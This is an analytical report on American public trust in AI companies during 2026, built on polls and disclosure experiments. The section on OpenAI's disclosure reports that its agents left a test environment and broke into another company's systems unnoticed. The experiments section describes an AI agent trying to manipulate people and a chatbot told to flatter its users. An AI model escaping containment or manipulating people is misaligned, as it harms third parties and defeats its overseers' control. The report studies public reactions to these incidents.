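| Whom voters sided with | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47% | 78% | 60% | 14% |
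| Hegseth and the Department of War | 31% | 4% | 17% | 62% |

Republicans look much friendlier to Anthropic in the earlier poll, where 39% of those aware of the dispute saw a penalty as overreach and 44% thought it necessary. Trump's attack on 27 February may well have turned them against the company, which would fit Downs's idea that people take their opinion from their party. The polls cannot establish this, because the earlier one asked about a penalty and the later one asked people to choose between Anthropic and a named member of a Republican cabinet.

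The wording clearly mattered in the first poll. When the question did not mention Anthropic, 65% of Republicans agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees. Many of them apparently support the principle but not the company that acted on it.

Both pollsters asked about the part of the week that involved the government, but neither's published results include a question about the dropped pledge. The polls therefore don't show how many Americans knew that Anthropic had weakened its framework or what those who knew thought of it, and they can't support the claim that the public didn't care.

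Neither poll measures trust in Anthropic's safety claims. A voter can side with the company because she dislikes Hegseth, or because she thinks businesses should choose their customers. In Change Research's poll, 42% said a company should decide how the military uses its technology, 23% preferred a compromise, and 17% would let the military use it regardless. Anthropic's 47% support is close to that 42%, so much of it may come from people who think any company should make that decision.

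### The fight people could see

Digiday concluded that the public was responding to "the fight it can see — not the fine print it can't". The week's events offer some support for this. Claude's downloads doubled just after Anthropic weakened its main safety document, although a public that followed such documents might have been expected to turn away. The dispute also had a deadline, named opponents and a clear outcome, while specialists took weeks to assess the change to the safety document.

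But the change was well publicized. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in its first sentence that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, and The Wall Street Journal and TIME also covered it. Anyone who missed or ignored the news may have been more interested in the Pentagon, or may have agreed with the specialists who had never expected Anthropic to pause.

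Anthropic's ban on two uses of Claude was also a safety policy, so it is misleading to contrast the refusal with "policy". The company kept the ban when doing so was expensive. By the logic of costly signals, a company that cared little about those uses would have signed and kept the contract, so the refusal gave people evidence about Anthropic that a document could not. The pause promise had never faced a comparable test. On this view, people who moved to Claude were paying attention to the better evidence.

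It is debatable how much the refusal cost Anthropic. Digiday suggested that the lost $200 million might turn out to be the best marketing money Silicon Valley had spent in years, and if so, the refusal would be weak evidence of the company's commitment. But Anthropic could not have counted on that when Amodei refused. The Pentagon was threatening to use emergency powers to force it to comply, and to give it a label that the government had never before applied to an American company. The formal letter was narrower than the threat. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it affected only the use of Claude directly in military contracts, so the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

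The legal consequences of the refusal continued for months. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington let the supply-chain designation stand while a separate case continued. Lin ruled for Anthropic again on 27 August (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). A month later, seven months after the refusal, a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

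The stronger objection to the new users' reasoning is that they may have trusted Anthropic for the wrong thing. Its conduct in February was good evidence that it would stop a powerful customer from misusing Claude, but much weaker evidence that it would hold back a model too dangerous to release, which is what the framework is for. In the same week that Anthropic acted more firmly against misuse by a customer, it loosened its written commitment to hold back dangerous models.

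Some people may also have misunderstood what Anthropic refused. Sensor Tower's post says the company declined to partner with the Pentagon, but it was asking to continue the partnership with two exceptions. By 4 March, newspapers were reporting that Anthropic had reopened talks and that the military was using Claude in the war against Iran. Anyone who had switched to Claude to avoid a military supplier was still using one.

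The people who switched were also a small group. Even if a different American adult had made each of Claude's 185,510 downloads on 1 March, they would have been less than one in a thousand American adults. Only chatbot users who cared a good deal would have deleted ChatGPT within a day. The rest of the public might have reacted the same way, the opposite way or not at all.

The hardest problem is that Anthropic did both things in the same week. Suppose 44% of adults heard about the dispute, the most that Morning Consult's awareness figures allow, and their trust in Anthropic rose by 5 points on average. Suppose also that 10% heard about the dropped promise and their trust fell by 20 points. The dispute would have raised average trust by 2.2 points and the dropped promise would have lowered it by 2, leaving a gain of 0.2. A pollster would see no change and might conclude that nobody had noticed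 either event. The small rise in Anthropic's net trust over the year to April 2026 is consistent with this explanation, but also with many others.

Daily figures for 25 February would help slightly, because by then the press had reported the dropped promise and Amodei had not yet refused in public. Sensor Tower's daily figures for Claude start on the 27th, however, and Hegseth's ultimatum was already news on the 25th, so it could also have affected that day's figures. The timing makes the public's reaction to the revision hard to measure, though there is no sign that Anthropic chose the date to bury it, and drafts had been circulating for months.

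### Whether the gains lasted

Anthropic benefited from the first week of March, but later figures do not show whether it kept those gains. Sensor Tower's post stops on 3 March, when ChatGPT's uninstalls were still rising by 8% a day despite the previous day's amendment. Nobody appears to have published a later series for ChatGPT's uninstalls or Claude's downloads. By late March, the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) was describing the immediate controversy as possibly fading, despite a #QuitGPT campaign, a protest outside the Capitol and the resignation of OpenAI's head of hardware.

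ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell from above 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% by 31 May, its lowest ever, according to Sensor Tower figures reported in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026). But the decline had started well before the Pentagon deal. Apptopia, another analytics firm, estimated that ChatGPT's share among the seven leading chatbot apps in the United States fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while Gemini's rose from 13% to 25% and Claude's from 1.5% to 4%. The two firms define the market differently, so their figures can't be combined into one series, but both show ChatGPT losing share to several competitors for longer than one scandal could explain.

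Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users in June and that people were increasingly choosing Gemini. Google had not publicly refused the Pentagon or replaced Anthropic in the classified contract, so its gains are hard to interpret as users' judgment of the dispute.

The payments company Ramp reported that 56% of organisations paying for generative AI were using Anthropic by March, up from 29% a year earlier. Growth on that scale must have begun long before February, and companies choose suppliers largely for how well the models work. Still, the supply-chain label seems not to have driven most of these customers away, at least at first.

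Later polls could not easily isolate the public's reaction to the February revision. Further versions of the framework followed, and in June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Any change in trust between February and a poll taken after that could have been a response to these later events.

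## June to October 2026: a forced withdrawal, disclosed incidents and new pledges

Four more events from June to October 2026 could have changed Americans' trust in AI companies. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, AI companies called for a slowdown, and six of them accepted voluntary safety principles. The table shows the nearest polls before and after each event, including the survey in Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* and several Reuters/Ipsos polls, whose interview dates come from Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026).

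| Event | Date | Poll before | Poll after | Same question reported for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government forces Anthropic to withdraw two models | 12 June | Reuters/Ipsos, 3–8 June | Verasight, 18–19 June | No |
| OpenAI discloses the break-in | Summer, by 18 August | Verasight, 18–19 June | Just Capital, 18 August | No |
| AI companies call for a slowdown | By 12 September | Reuters/Ipsos, August | Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | Yes |
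| Six companies accept voluntary principles | 29 September | Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | Reuters/Ipsos, 30 September–5 October | No |

The one repeated question was about AI's effect on society, not about trust in the companies.

### Who should judge a model's safety

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic had not weakened its safety policy on the day of the withdrawal, so it is not obvious whether trust should have risen or fallen. Some people may have concluded that the models were unsafe, and others that the government was continuing its dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon contract.

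The nearest baseline for opinion of the company is more than a month older. In the co/efficient survey of early May, published by Veleonis, Amodei's net favourability was −33, compared with −51 for Altman and −66 for Zuckerberg. The Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended four days before the withdrawal was much larger, with 4,531 interviews and a margin of error of 1.5 points (Ipsos, 2026), but it covered AI in general. CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI* reported that the poll found 73% of Americans were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023.

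A week after the withdrawal, Verasight asked adults whom they would trust more, if they had to pick, to determine whether the model was safe. Thirty per cent chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) lists the interview dates as 18 to 29 June, but Verasight's results page lists 18 and 19 June. The 29 June end date is probably an error, since the article was published that day.

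The government's lead of two to one may exaggerate how much people preferred its judgement. Verasight did not offer "neither" as an answer, so people who distrusted both had to choose one or say they didn't know enough. It had also just asked whether AI companies propose regulations to protect the public or to benefit themselves, which may have made some respondents more suspicious of Anthropic. Few people had direct experience to draw on, as 9% of those who had heard of at least one AI tool had used Claude in the previous 30 days.

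Democrats' answers suggest that people can side with a company without trusting it to judge its own products. In March, 78% of Democratic voters sided with Anthropic against Hegseth. In June, Verasight reported, Democrats too were more likely to trust the government than Anthropic to judge the model, though the gap was widest among Republicans, at 38% to 9%. The March question named a Republican politician, while the June question mentioned only "the U.S. government", which may have made people think of safety inspectors. On safety disputes in general, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans wanted the government to have the final say. Democrats may also have cooled towards Anthropic since March, but the two questions are too different to show that.

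The Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel allows a better comparison over time, because its first wave came before the withdrawal and its second began four days after. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first wave and 76% in the second. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%, well within the margin of error.

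Wlezien's thermostatic model predicts that people who notice the government acting forcefully on AI will want less regulation. Instead, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%. Among people who answered both waves, the rise was 3.4 points, just inside the 3.7-point margin of error. Many people may not have noticed the withdrawal, as Verasight's 56% suggests, or they may have seen it as a political fight rather than regulation.

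Annenberg interviewed about half of its second sample between 16 and 28 June, while the models were unavailable, and the rest from 7 July, after the models had returned. Its report does not give separate results for the two halves. With about 650 people in each, only a difference of roughly 7 points or more would have been distinguishable from chance.

### How people received OpenAI's disclosure

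Over the summer OpenAI revealed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into another company's systems, and that neither company had noticed at first, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The news could raise or lower trust. Failing to contain the agents is evidence against OpenAI's ability, but disclosing the failure is some evidence of its integrity. OpenAI deserves less credit for the disclosure if it could not have kept the incident secret, which would have been difficult with a second company involved.

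Later coverage mostly reported the break-in without mentioning that OpenAI had disclosed it. In September, Reuters cited the incident as an example of the risks AI poses to cybersecurity. In October, in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, it wrote of "reports of AI agents running amok and hacking into corporate computer networks". The plural may cover other incidents too, but the sentence names no company and does not mention that a developer had disclosed an incident itself. People who learned of the break-in this way might have lost trust in the whole industry, and they had no reason to credit OpenAI with disclosing it.

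So many people were already worried about hacking that polls also had little room to show an increase. In June, 90% of Verasight's respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI being used for large-scale cyberattacks on infrastructure, and 51% were very concerned. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October found that 73%, including majorities in both parties and every age group, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two questions differ, so the figures do not show whether the disclosure made people more worried.

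Rutgers found that 30% of Americans said they were angry about AI in August, up from 19% in late 2024. But the two surveys were more than a year and a half apart, a period that included layoffs, deepfakes and fights over data centres, so they cannot show how much of the rise followed OpenAI's news.

Some critics think companies lose trust by talking about danger at all. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, published in Fortune, Gioino (2026) argued that Amodei implies the whole industry is unsafe by constantly associating Anthropic with safety. She wrote that airlines learned to keep the word out of their advertising because it made passengers think of crashes. Amodei had rejected this explanation, blaming AI's poor image on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it had promised.

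Gioino's evidence is an analogy and polls showing that opinion got worse, which other causes could explain. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 83% of Americans did not know who Amodei was in early October, so he is an unlikely cause, though his warnings could still reach people through news stories that do not name him. Airlines could drop safety from their advertising without leaving passengers uninformed because safety information moved into compulsory briefings. If AI companies stopped publicly discussing risks, people would have much less to judge them by.

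### Calls for a slowdown

By 12 September, when the New York Times published a report cited by Navigator Research, Amodei and other AI leaders were calling for slower development, and major companies wanted greater oversight and safety standards. Earlier that month, an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned because he feared AI might wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%.

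Under costly signaling theory, the resignation is more informative than a company's call for a slowdown, because the researcher gave up his job, while the company gives up nothing until it slows down. But the resignation mainly shows how dangerous he thought AI was. It does not establish that Anthropic was less careful than its rivals, so someone could reasonably respond by fearing AI more without trusting Anthropic less.

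Reuters/Ipsos interviewed 1,277 adults from 17 to 20 September, and 69% said they had followed the news that companies were calling for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 39%, up from 36% in August, while 11% thought its impact was positive and the rest were unsure or did not answer. The Straits Times noted that 39% was the highest figure since the question began in March, but chance alone could produce a difference of roughly 4 points between two polls of this size. Even if the rise was real and came entirely from people who had followed the news, the negative share among them grew by only about 4 points.

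The same poll found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. This question is the closest the series comes to measuring trust in the companies' safety claims. The report gives no earlier figure, so it is unclear whether the companies' call reassured people, alarmed them or made no difference.

Much of the public supported slowing AI development before the companies asked for it. In Just Capital's survey of 1,000 adults on 18 August, 72% supported pausing or slowing development so that people could evaluate each new model more carefully. In September, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be a bad thing. The questions differed, and about a third of the September respondents were unsure or did not answer, so the lower figure does not show that support fell. An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October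 found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

Just Capital also asked how a slowdown would affect people's trust in AI models, and 55% said their trust would increase. This is weak evidence of what would happen, because people were predicting their own reactions, and saying that a slowdown would raise their trust is an easy way to express approval of one. A "slowdown" could also mean anything from a few weeks' delay at one company to an international treaty, so respondents could imagine the version they liked best. Particular companies would carry out a real slowdown, and people might doubt their motives. It would also have costs, and 33% of respondents said that more competition from Chinese models would be a major problem if development paused.

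Many people would not hear about a real slowdown, either. The September news reached 69% of adults. If a slowdown reached the same share, and the 55% who predicted an increase in trust were right but no more likely than others to hear the news, trust would rise among about 38% of adults.

The question was also about models rather than companies, and a person may trust a carefully tested model without trusting the firm that sells it. Daily AI users were the most likely to predict that their trust would grow, at 72%, but they are a minority and may have trusted the models more to begin with. Just Capital used a non-probability sample, so it could not calculate a margin of error. Measuring trust before and after a real delay, such as the one Anthropic announced on 30 November, would be a better test.

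### Principles without penalties

CNA pointed out that the White House accord of 29 September stated no consequences for a company that breaks its principles. Game theory suggests that such a pledge gave the public little reason to trust the six companies more, at least until the promised auditors had examined something.

The Reuters/Ipsos interviews ran from 30 September to 5 October, starting the day after the accord was signed, but the published questions were mostly about government. Among registered voters, 57% said that the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Support for stricter government regulation was 80% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans. The accord evidently did not persuade most voters that the companies could regulate themselves, though it is unclear how many had heard of it.

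Navigator Research found a much larger change. In its survey of 1 to 5 October, 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% in September. Net favourability rose by 10 points overall, by 16 points among Republicans (from −1 to +15) and by 22 points among men aged 55 and over (from −10 to +12).

The timing fits a reaction to the White House summit, where Trump had argued that the companies should regulate themselves. He also signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". Republicans moved more than the country as a whole, as Downs's theory would suggest. But in December 2025 net favourability had been +17 among Republicans and +10 among older men, about the same as in October. September may have been the unusual month, either because the warnings about AI briefly lowered opinion or because that month's sample was more negative by chance. Also, 59%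 of respondents had heard little or nothing about Trump's announcements, although it is unclear from Navigator's write-up whether the question covered the summit, the order or both.

Favourability towards AI also differs from trust in the companies that make it. In the same survey, chief executives' ratings were still negative, and they are easy to misread beside the May figures because many respondents did not know the executives. Altman's net favourability was −9, compared with −51 in May's co/efficient survey, but 65% of Navigator's respondents did not know him. Of the whole sample, 13% were favourable and 22% unfavourable, so his net rating among those with an opinion was −26. The same calculation turns Amodei's −6 into −33, matching his May figure. The rest of the gap for Altman could come from the different samples, since co/efficient surveyed only registered voters.

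The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, which began ten days after the accord, found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Nearly everyone chose a side, whereas half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents in September had not. The rise from 39% to 57% therefore does not mean that opinion worsened sharply in three weeks. Two-thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

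The clearest way to detect a rise in trust after the accord would be to repeat a poll question asked just before it. Quinnipiac's September finding that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies could serve as the baseline. Other evidence uses different wording, so it cannot show a change. Johnson (2026) wrote in a TIME opinion article on 21 October, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, that most voters did not trust these leaders to make decisions in society's interest. On 13 November YouGov published a question about the same people, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026). Nothing in the October results shows that trust in the companies rose.

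### Wide awareness, small movement

Americans were more likely to know about the industry-wide calls for a slowdown than about disputes involving a single company. The table compares four polls, including the Morning Consult survey on the Pentagon dispute. The polls asked different questions, so the gaps between them are approximate.

| News | Poll | Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute | Morning Consult, 25 February | At most 44% had heard more than "not much" |
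| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Verasight, 18–19 June | 44% felt familiar enough to give an opinion |
| Calls for a slowdown | Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | 69% had followed the news |
| White House summit or renaming order | Navigator Research, 1–5 October | At most 41% had heard more than a little |

Lack of awareness does not seem to be the only reason opinion changed little. If it were, the slowdown news should have shifted opinion more than the other news did, but the only measure taken both before and after it rose by 3 points. Many people may have heard nothing that contradicted their beliefs, because warnings that AI is dangerous do not surprise someone who already fears it.

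Reuters/Ipsos's longest comparison fits this explanation. In October, 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. In between, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and AI researchers publicly warned of extinction. The stable share could also hide opposite changes, with some people growing more worried and others less, as happened with Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in AI. Ipsos's *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people could not control when asked in August 2025, but that question's wording is too different for the gap between 67% and 62% to show a fall in fear.

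In Ipsos polls from June to October, 73% of respondents were worried about the increased use of AI, 73% were worried that companies are not doing enough, 73% preferred safe development to staying ahead of other countries, and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking. Because these are four different questions, the repeated figure is a coincidence and does not show that opinion was stable.

Even comparing August with September cannot isolate the effect of the companies' calls. In the first three weeks of September, OpenAI also announced that Astra had crossed its critical threshold for cyberattack ability, and the Anthropic researcher resigned. The 3-point rise, if real, could be due to the calls, either of these events, or the campaign for the November elections, in which AI had become a significant issue. The accord came only 17 days after the slowdown news. Some voters interviewed at the start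 of the next Reuters/Ipsos poll may not yet have heard about the principles and may still have been reacting to the warnings.

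## Experiments: what disclosure does to trust

When several events happen close together, as they did in September 2026, polls show only their combined effect. A randomised experiment can isolate the effect of one of them. Researchers randomly choose who reads a disclosure, then ask everyone the same question about trust. Both groups have lived through the same news and contain about the same share of Republicans, ChatGPT users and people angry about data centres. If the people who read the disclosure trust the company less, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the disclosure caused it.

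Many of these studies report the size of an effect as d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

No one appears to have published an experiment that uses a real AI developer's safety framework or test report. The closest studies are about invented companies, certificates on AI products, warnings on chatbots, and people who admit to using AI.

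### Companies that explain themselves

The experiment closest to the subject, *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025), used short descriptions of fictional AI companies. Each description combined five traits, and each trait had a good, a middling and a bad version, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible companies. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore each graded 40 of them. The first 13 were practice and did not count, though participants did not know this. The other 27 gave 16,200 grades in total.

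The table shows how many points each version added to a company's grade, compared with the bad version of the same trait.

| Trait | Bad version | Middling version | Good version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | gives no explanation of how its AI works | selective explanations: +0.87 | full explanations: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | has no vision of the benefits to society and ignores customers' feedback | has the vision but ignores feedback: +0.69 | has the vision and uses feedback: +1.52 |
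| Standards | follows its own internal standards | national industry standards: +0.47 | international industry standards: +0.62 |
| Training data | a little public data | a lot of public data: +0.43 | a little data designed for the task: +0.02 |
| Reliability | works in standard situations | also in some complex ones: +0.12 | also in many complex ones: +0.14 |

The company with the bad version of every feature averaged about 2.9, though Prissé and colleagues do not state the highest possible grade. If the effects simply add up, the best combination would score about 7.4, and full explanations alone would account for 40% of the difference between the two. Every effect in the table is too large to be explained by chance except the +0.02 for specially designed data, which suggests that participants did not recognise such data as a strength.

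Participants then chose between pairs of companies that were middling in everything except one trait each. When the unusual traits were good, 57.5% preferred full explanations to benevolence, and 63.3% preferred them to international standards. When the unusual traits were bad, standards mattered more. 56% preferred a company that had no vision of the benefits and ignored its customers to one that followed only its own rules. The company that followed only its own rules did no better than one that explained nothing. People may therefore see outside standards mainly as a minimum, so that following them earns a company little credit but not following them lowers trust. A voluntary safety framework is a set of internal standards, which this experiment treated as the bad version of the standards trait.

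The large effect of transparency does not mean that publishing a system card would raise trust. Participants read that a company "provides full explanations", but they never saw an explanation. They approved of openness as a trait, whereas a real report may contain alarming details. The explanations were also about how the technology works rather than how dangerous it is. Participants graded 40 companies in a row that differed in only five ways, which probably made them pay more attention to those five things than they otherwise would. They were recruited from Telegram groups for people who take part in experiments, and their average age was 32, so they do not represent Singapore, let alone the United States.

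Openness may also work better on some people than on others. In *AI algorithm transparency, pipelines for trust not prisms*, Park and Young Yoon (2025) ran an online experiment with four groups, varying how transparent a company was about its algorithm and how much the issue mattered to participants. People with a negative view of AI in general tended to trust the parent company less, and high transparency weakened that link, particularly when the issue mattered to them. This is encouraging for companies that publish safety reports, because the sceptics who care most about AI risk are also the most likely to read them. But the finding concerns the gap in trust between sceptics and others, which a company could narrow without winning the sceptics over.

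### Certificates, and the missing experiment on audits

An independent audit might persuade people who do not believe what a company publishes about itself. There seem to be no published experiments on audits of AI developers. The best available evidence is about certificates for AI products, and it is mixed.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser at an online bank invest any part of it. Each person was randomly assigned one of four advisers: an AI with no information about how it had been checked; an AI described as certified by TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation; an AI described as guaranteed by a mathematical proof to function correctly; or a certified human adviser.

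| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no information about checks | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 |

Chance could easily account for the differences among the three AI advisers in both trust and money. The checks mainly changed how well people thought they understood the adviser, which rose from 2.95 with no information to 3.30 with the proof. Participants then learned that their investment had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% over an imaginary five years, which made a substantial difference to trust.

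The weak result may be partly due to the wording. The text about the certificate stated that certification did not ensure that the adviser functioned correctly. That is true of a certificate of good process, and an honest summary of an AI audit would need a similar statement.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, but trust increased among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants understood seals for verification least but wanted verification most. The White House accord of September 2026 promises independent auditors. If trust in the institution matters in the same way there, the accord's effect on the public would depend on whether people trust those auditors.

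Other studies found that certification labels raise trust. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a simple label raised trust in AI systems and people's intention to use them. Labels that listed the principles behind the certificate worked better still. The first experiment had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages, and most lived in Germany. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reports a similar result from a sample of 302 people that matched the Swiss census, with labels raising trust particularly where a mistake by the AI would be serious.

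De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less. If this applies to AI developers, the first company to pass a respected audit would reduce trust in its rivals, giving them a reason to seek audits as well. Polls that used an unaudited rival as the comparison would then overstate how much the audit had raised trust in the audited company.

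A label that raises trust in a product may not improve people's opinion of the company that makes it. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Most carried a traffic-light label showing how far the product met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. People trusted products with better labels more and would pay more for them, but the labels had no effect on how they rated the brand. Participants had seen each invented logo only briefly, so they may have forgotten which brand had which label. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a good safety report on a model will raise trust in its developer.

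Pfeuffer's participants also rated products without a label about the same as products with the middle label. A company with poor safeguards has little to gain from a label, because its products would get an average rating without one.

Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, told participants how well an AI system's training data was labelled, then showed some of them the system's results. Good labelling raised trust, but not when the system produced biased results. Together with the investment experiment, this suggests that one visible failure can outweigh a favourable audit.

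People may also read an assurance as covering more than it does. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which online shoppers took WebTrust, a seal that vouched for a website's business and security practices, as a sign that the products were good. Someone who hears that an AI company has passed an audit could similarly conclude that its chatbot gives accurate answers, even if the auditors only checked how the company protects its model weights. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that includes what the auditors examined and how confident they are. Researchers could easily test whether this helps by giving half of their participants a report with those statements and the other half a report without them.

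### Admitting a fault and being caught

Much of the talk about disclosure reducing trust comes from research on people who use AI at work. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people in various jobs, including professors, analysts and supervisors, and on organisations such as investment funds. Those who disclosed that they had used AI were consistently less trusted than those who did not. This held whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and the gap was smaller but still present among people who liked technology. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a feeling that using AI for the task was not legitimate.

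These results do not show that safety reports reduce trust in AI developers. A professor who admits that AI wrote her feedback reveals that she did less of the work herself, whereas a developer that publishes its safety test results reveals that it did some work.

However, one of Schilke and Reimann's findings may carry over to companies. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves. Suppose that admitting a dangerous fault would lower trust in a company by 4 points, and exposure by someone else would lower it by 10. If silence has no effect on trust unless the fault comes out, admitting it is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is above 40%. The chance was probably high for OpenAI's break-in in the summer of 2026, but many other faults are known only to staff, and a company that cares only about its reputation would keep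 quiet about those. This may partly explain why so few companies disclose much. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examined 1,049 AI incidents involving kinds of risk that the companies had not yet mentioned in their securities filings, and only 9% led to a later disclosure.

Exposing manipulation can greatly reduce trust. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to an AI agent that was trying to manipulate them. Those whose interface revealed the manipulation as it happened rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among those without the interface (d = 0.84). At that effect size, about 80% of people without the interface trusted the agent's intentions more than the typical person with it did.

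At the end, the researchers told all participants the agent's real goal. Those who had seen the manipulation exposed during the conversation still rated the agent's advice lower than those who learned of it only at the end (d between 0.34 and 0.51), so late disclosure did not fully correct the trust people had already formed. Someone who relies on a company's promise for two years and then learns that it was weaker than she thought may likewise keep some of her earlier trust.

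Trust in AI in general also fell in both groups. This evidence is weaker because everyone met the manipulative agent, so the researchers compared people's answers before and after, with no group that hadn't met it. If the fall was real, one system's bad behaviour lowered trust in unrelated systems. That would fit the decline in most American AI brands after October 2025.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of AI coding assistants, cites research that compared several ways companies can try to repair trust after a failure. Updating the model worked best, and denial tended to make distrust worse. On this evidence, OpenAI would regain more trust by showing that it had fixed its test environments than by explaining the break-in well.

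How much a company discloses may affect trust as much as whether it discloses anything. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read news articles written with the help of AI. A one-line notice about the AI did not reduce their trust or their willingness to subscribe. A detailed notice reduced both, even though it added that a human had reviewed the article and said where to report errors. Both kinds of notice led participants to check the articles' sources more often, and about two-thirds said they preferred detailed notices. With only 40 people the estimates are rough, but the results could help interpret the polls. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 89% of adults supported compulsory publication of safety tests, and some of them would presumably trust the companies less after reading the results.

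### Warnings of danger

Gioino argued in Fortune (2026) that Amodei's warnings feed distrust of AI, but also noted that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers. A single warning could have both effects. No published experiment seems to have tested how a company's warnings of extreme risks affect trust in it.

Warnings about everyday faults have small effects. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the person's side, and they randomly assigned which banner, if any, appeared above the chat.

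| Banner | Effect on trust in the chatbot's morals (d) | Effect on trust in its performance (d) |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI, not a human | none detectable | none detectable |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| The same, plus the harm this can do to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 |

A general notice had no effect on trust, while naming a particular fault lowered it slightly. Also mentioning harm to relationships and well-being did not lower trust further, which is some evidence that more frightening warnings don't necessarily reduce trust more. But these harms are far less severe than human extinction, so the result may not apply to warnings about extinction.

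The warnings did not change how people responded to the advice. Participants who saw them were just as convinced that they had been in the right as those who did not, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. A company could therefore publish an accurate warning and see its trust ratings fall slightly, while customers relied on its product as much as before.

A warning may even make some people trust an AI system more. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study of 52 people, quotes a participant who became more confident in a system because its disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits. This is only one participant's account, but companies might hope for the same reaction when they publish their models' dangers.

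*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) is a model for a better experiment on warnings. In March and April 2024, 1,491 members of a standing panel representative of American adults each read three short news items, one each on linguistics, medicine and dating. They were randomly assigned to read about either AI or other science. People trusted the AI advances less, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in dating. In linguistics, where the AI item was about the models behind ChatGPT, fear explained more of the gap than excitement, understanding or expected benefits did. The experiment did not randomise fear, so something else could have caused both the fear and the distrust. Since everyone read news, the study also cannot show whether reading about AI lowered trust compared with reading nothing.

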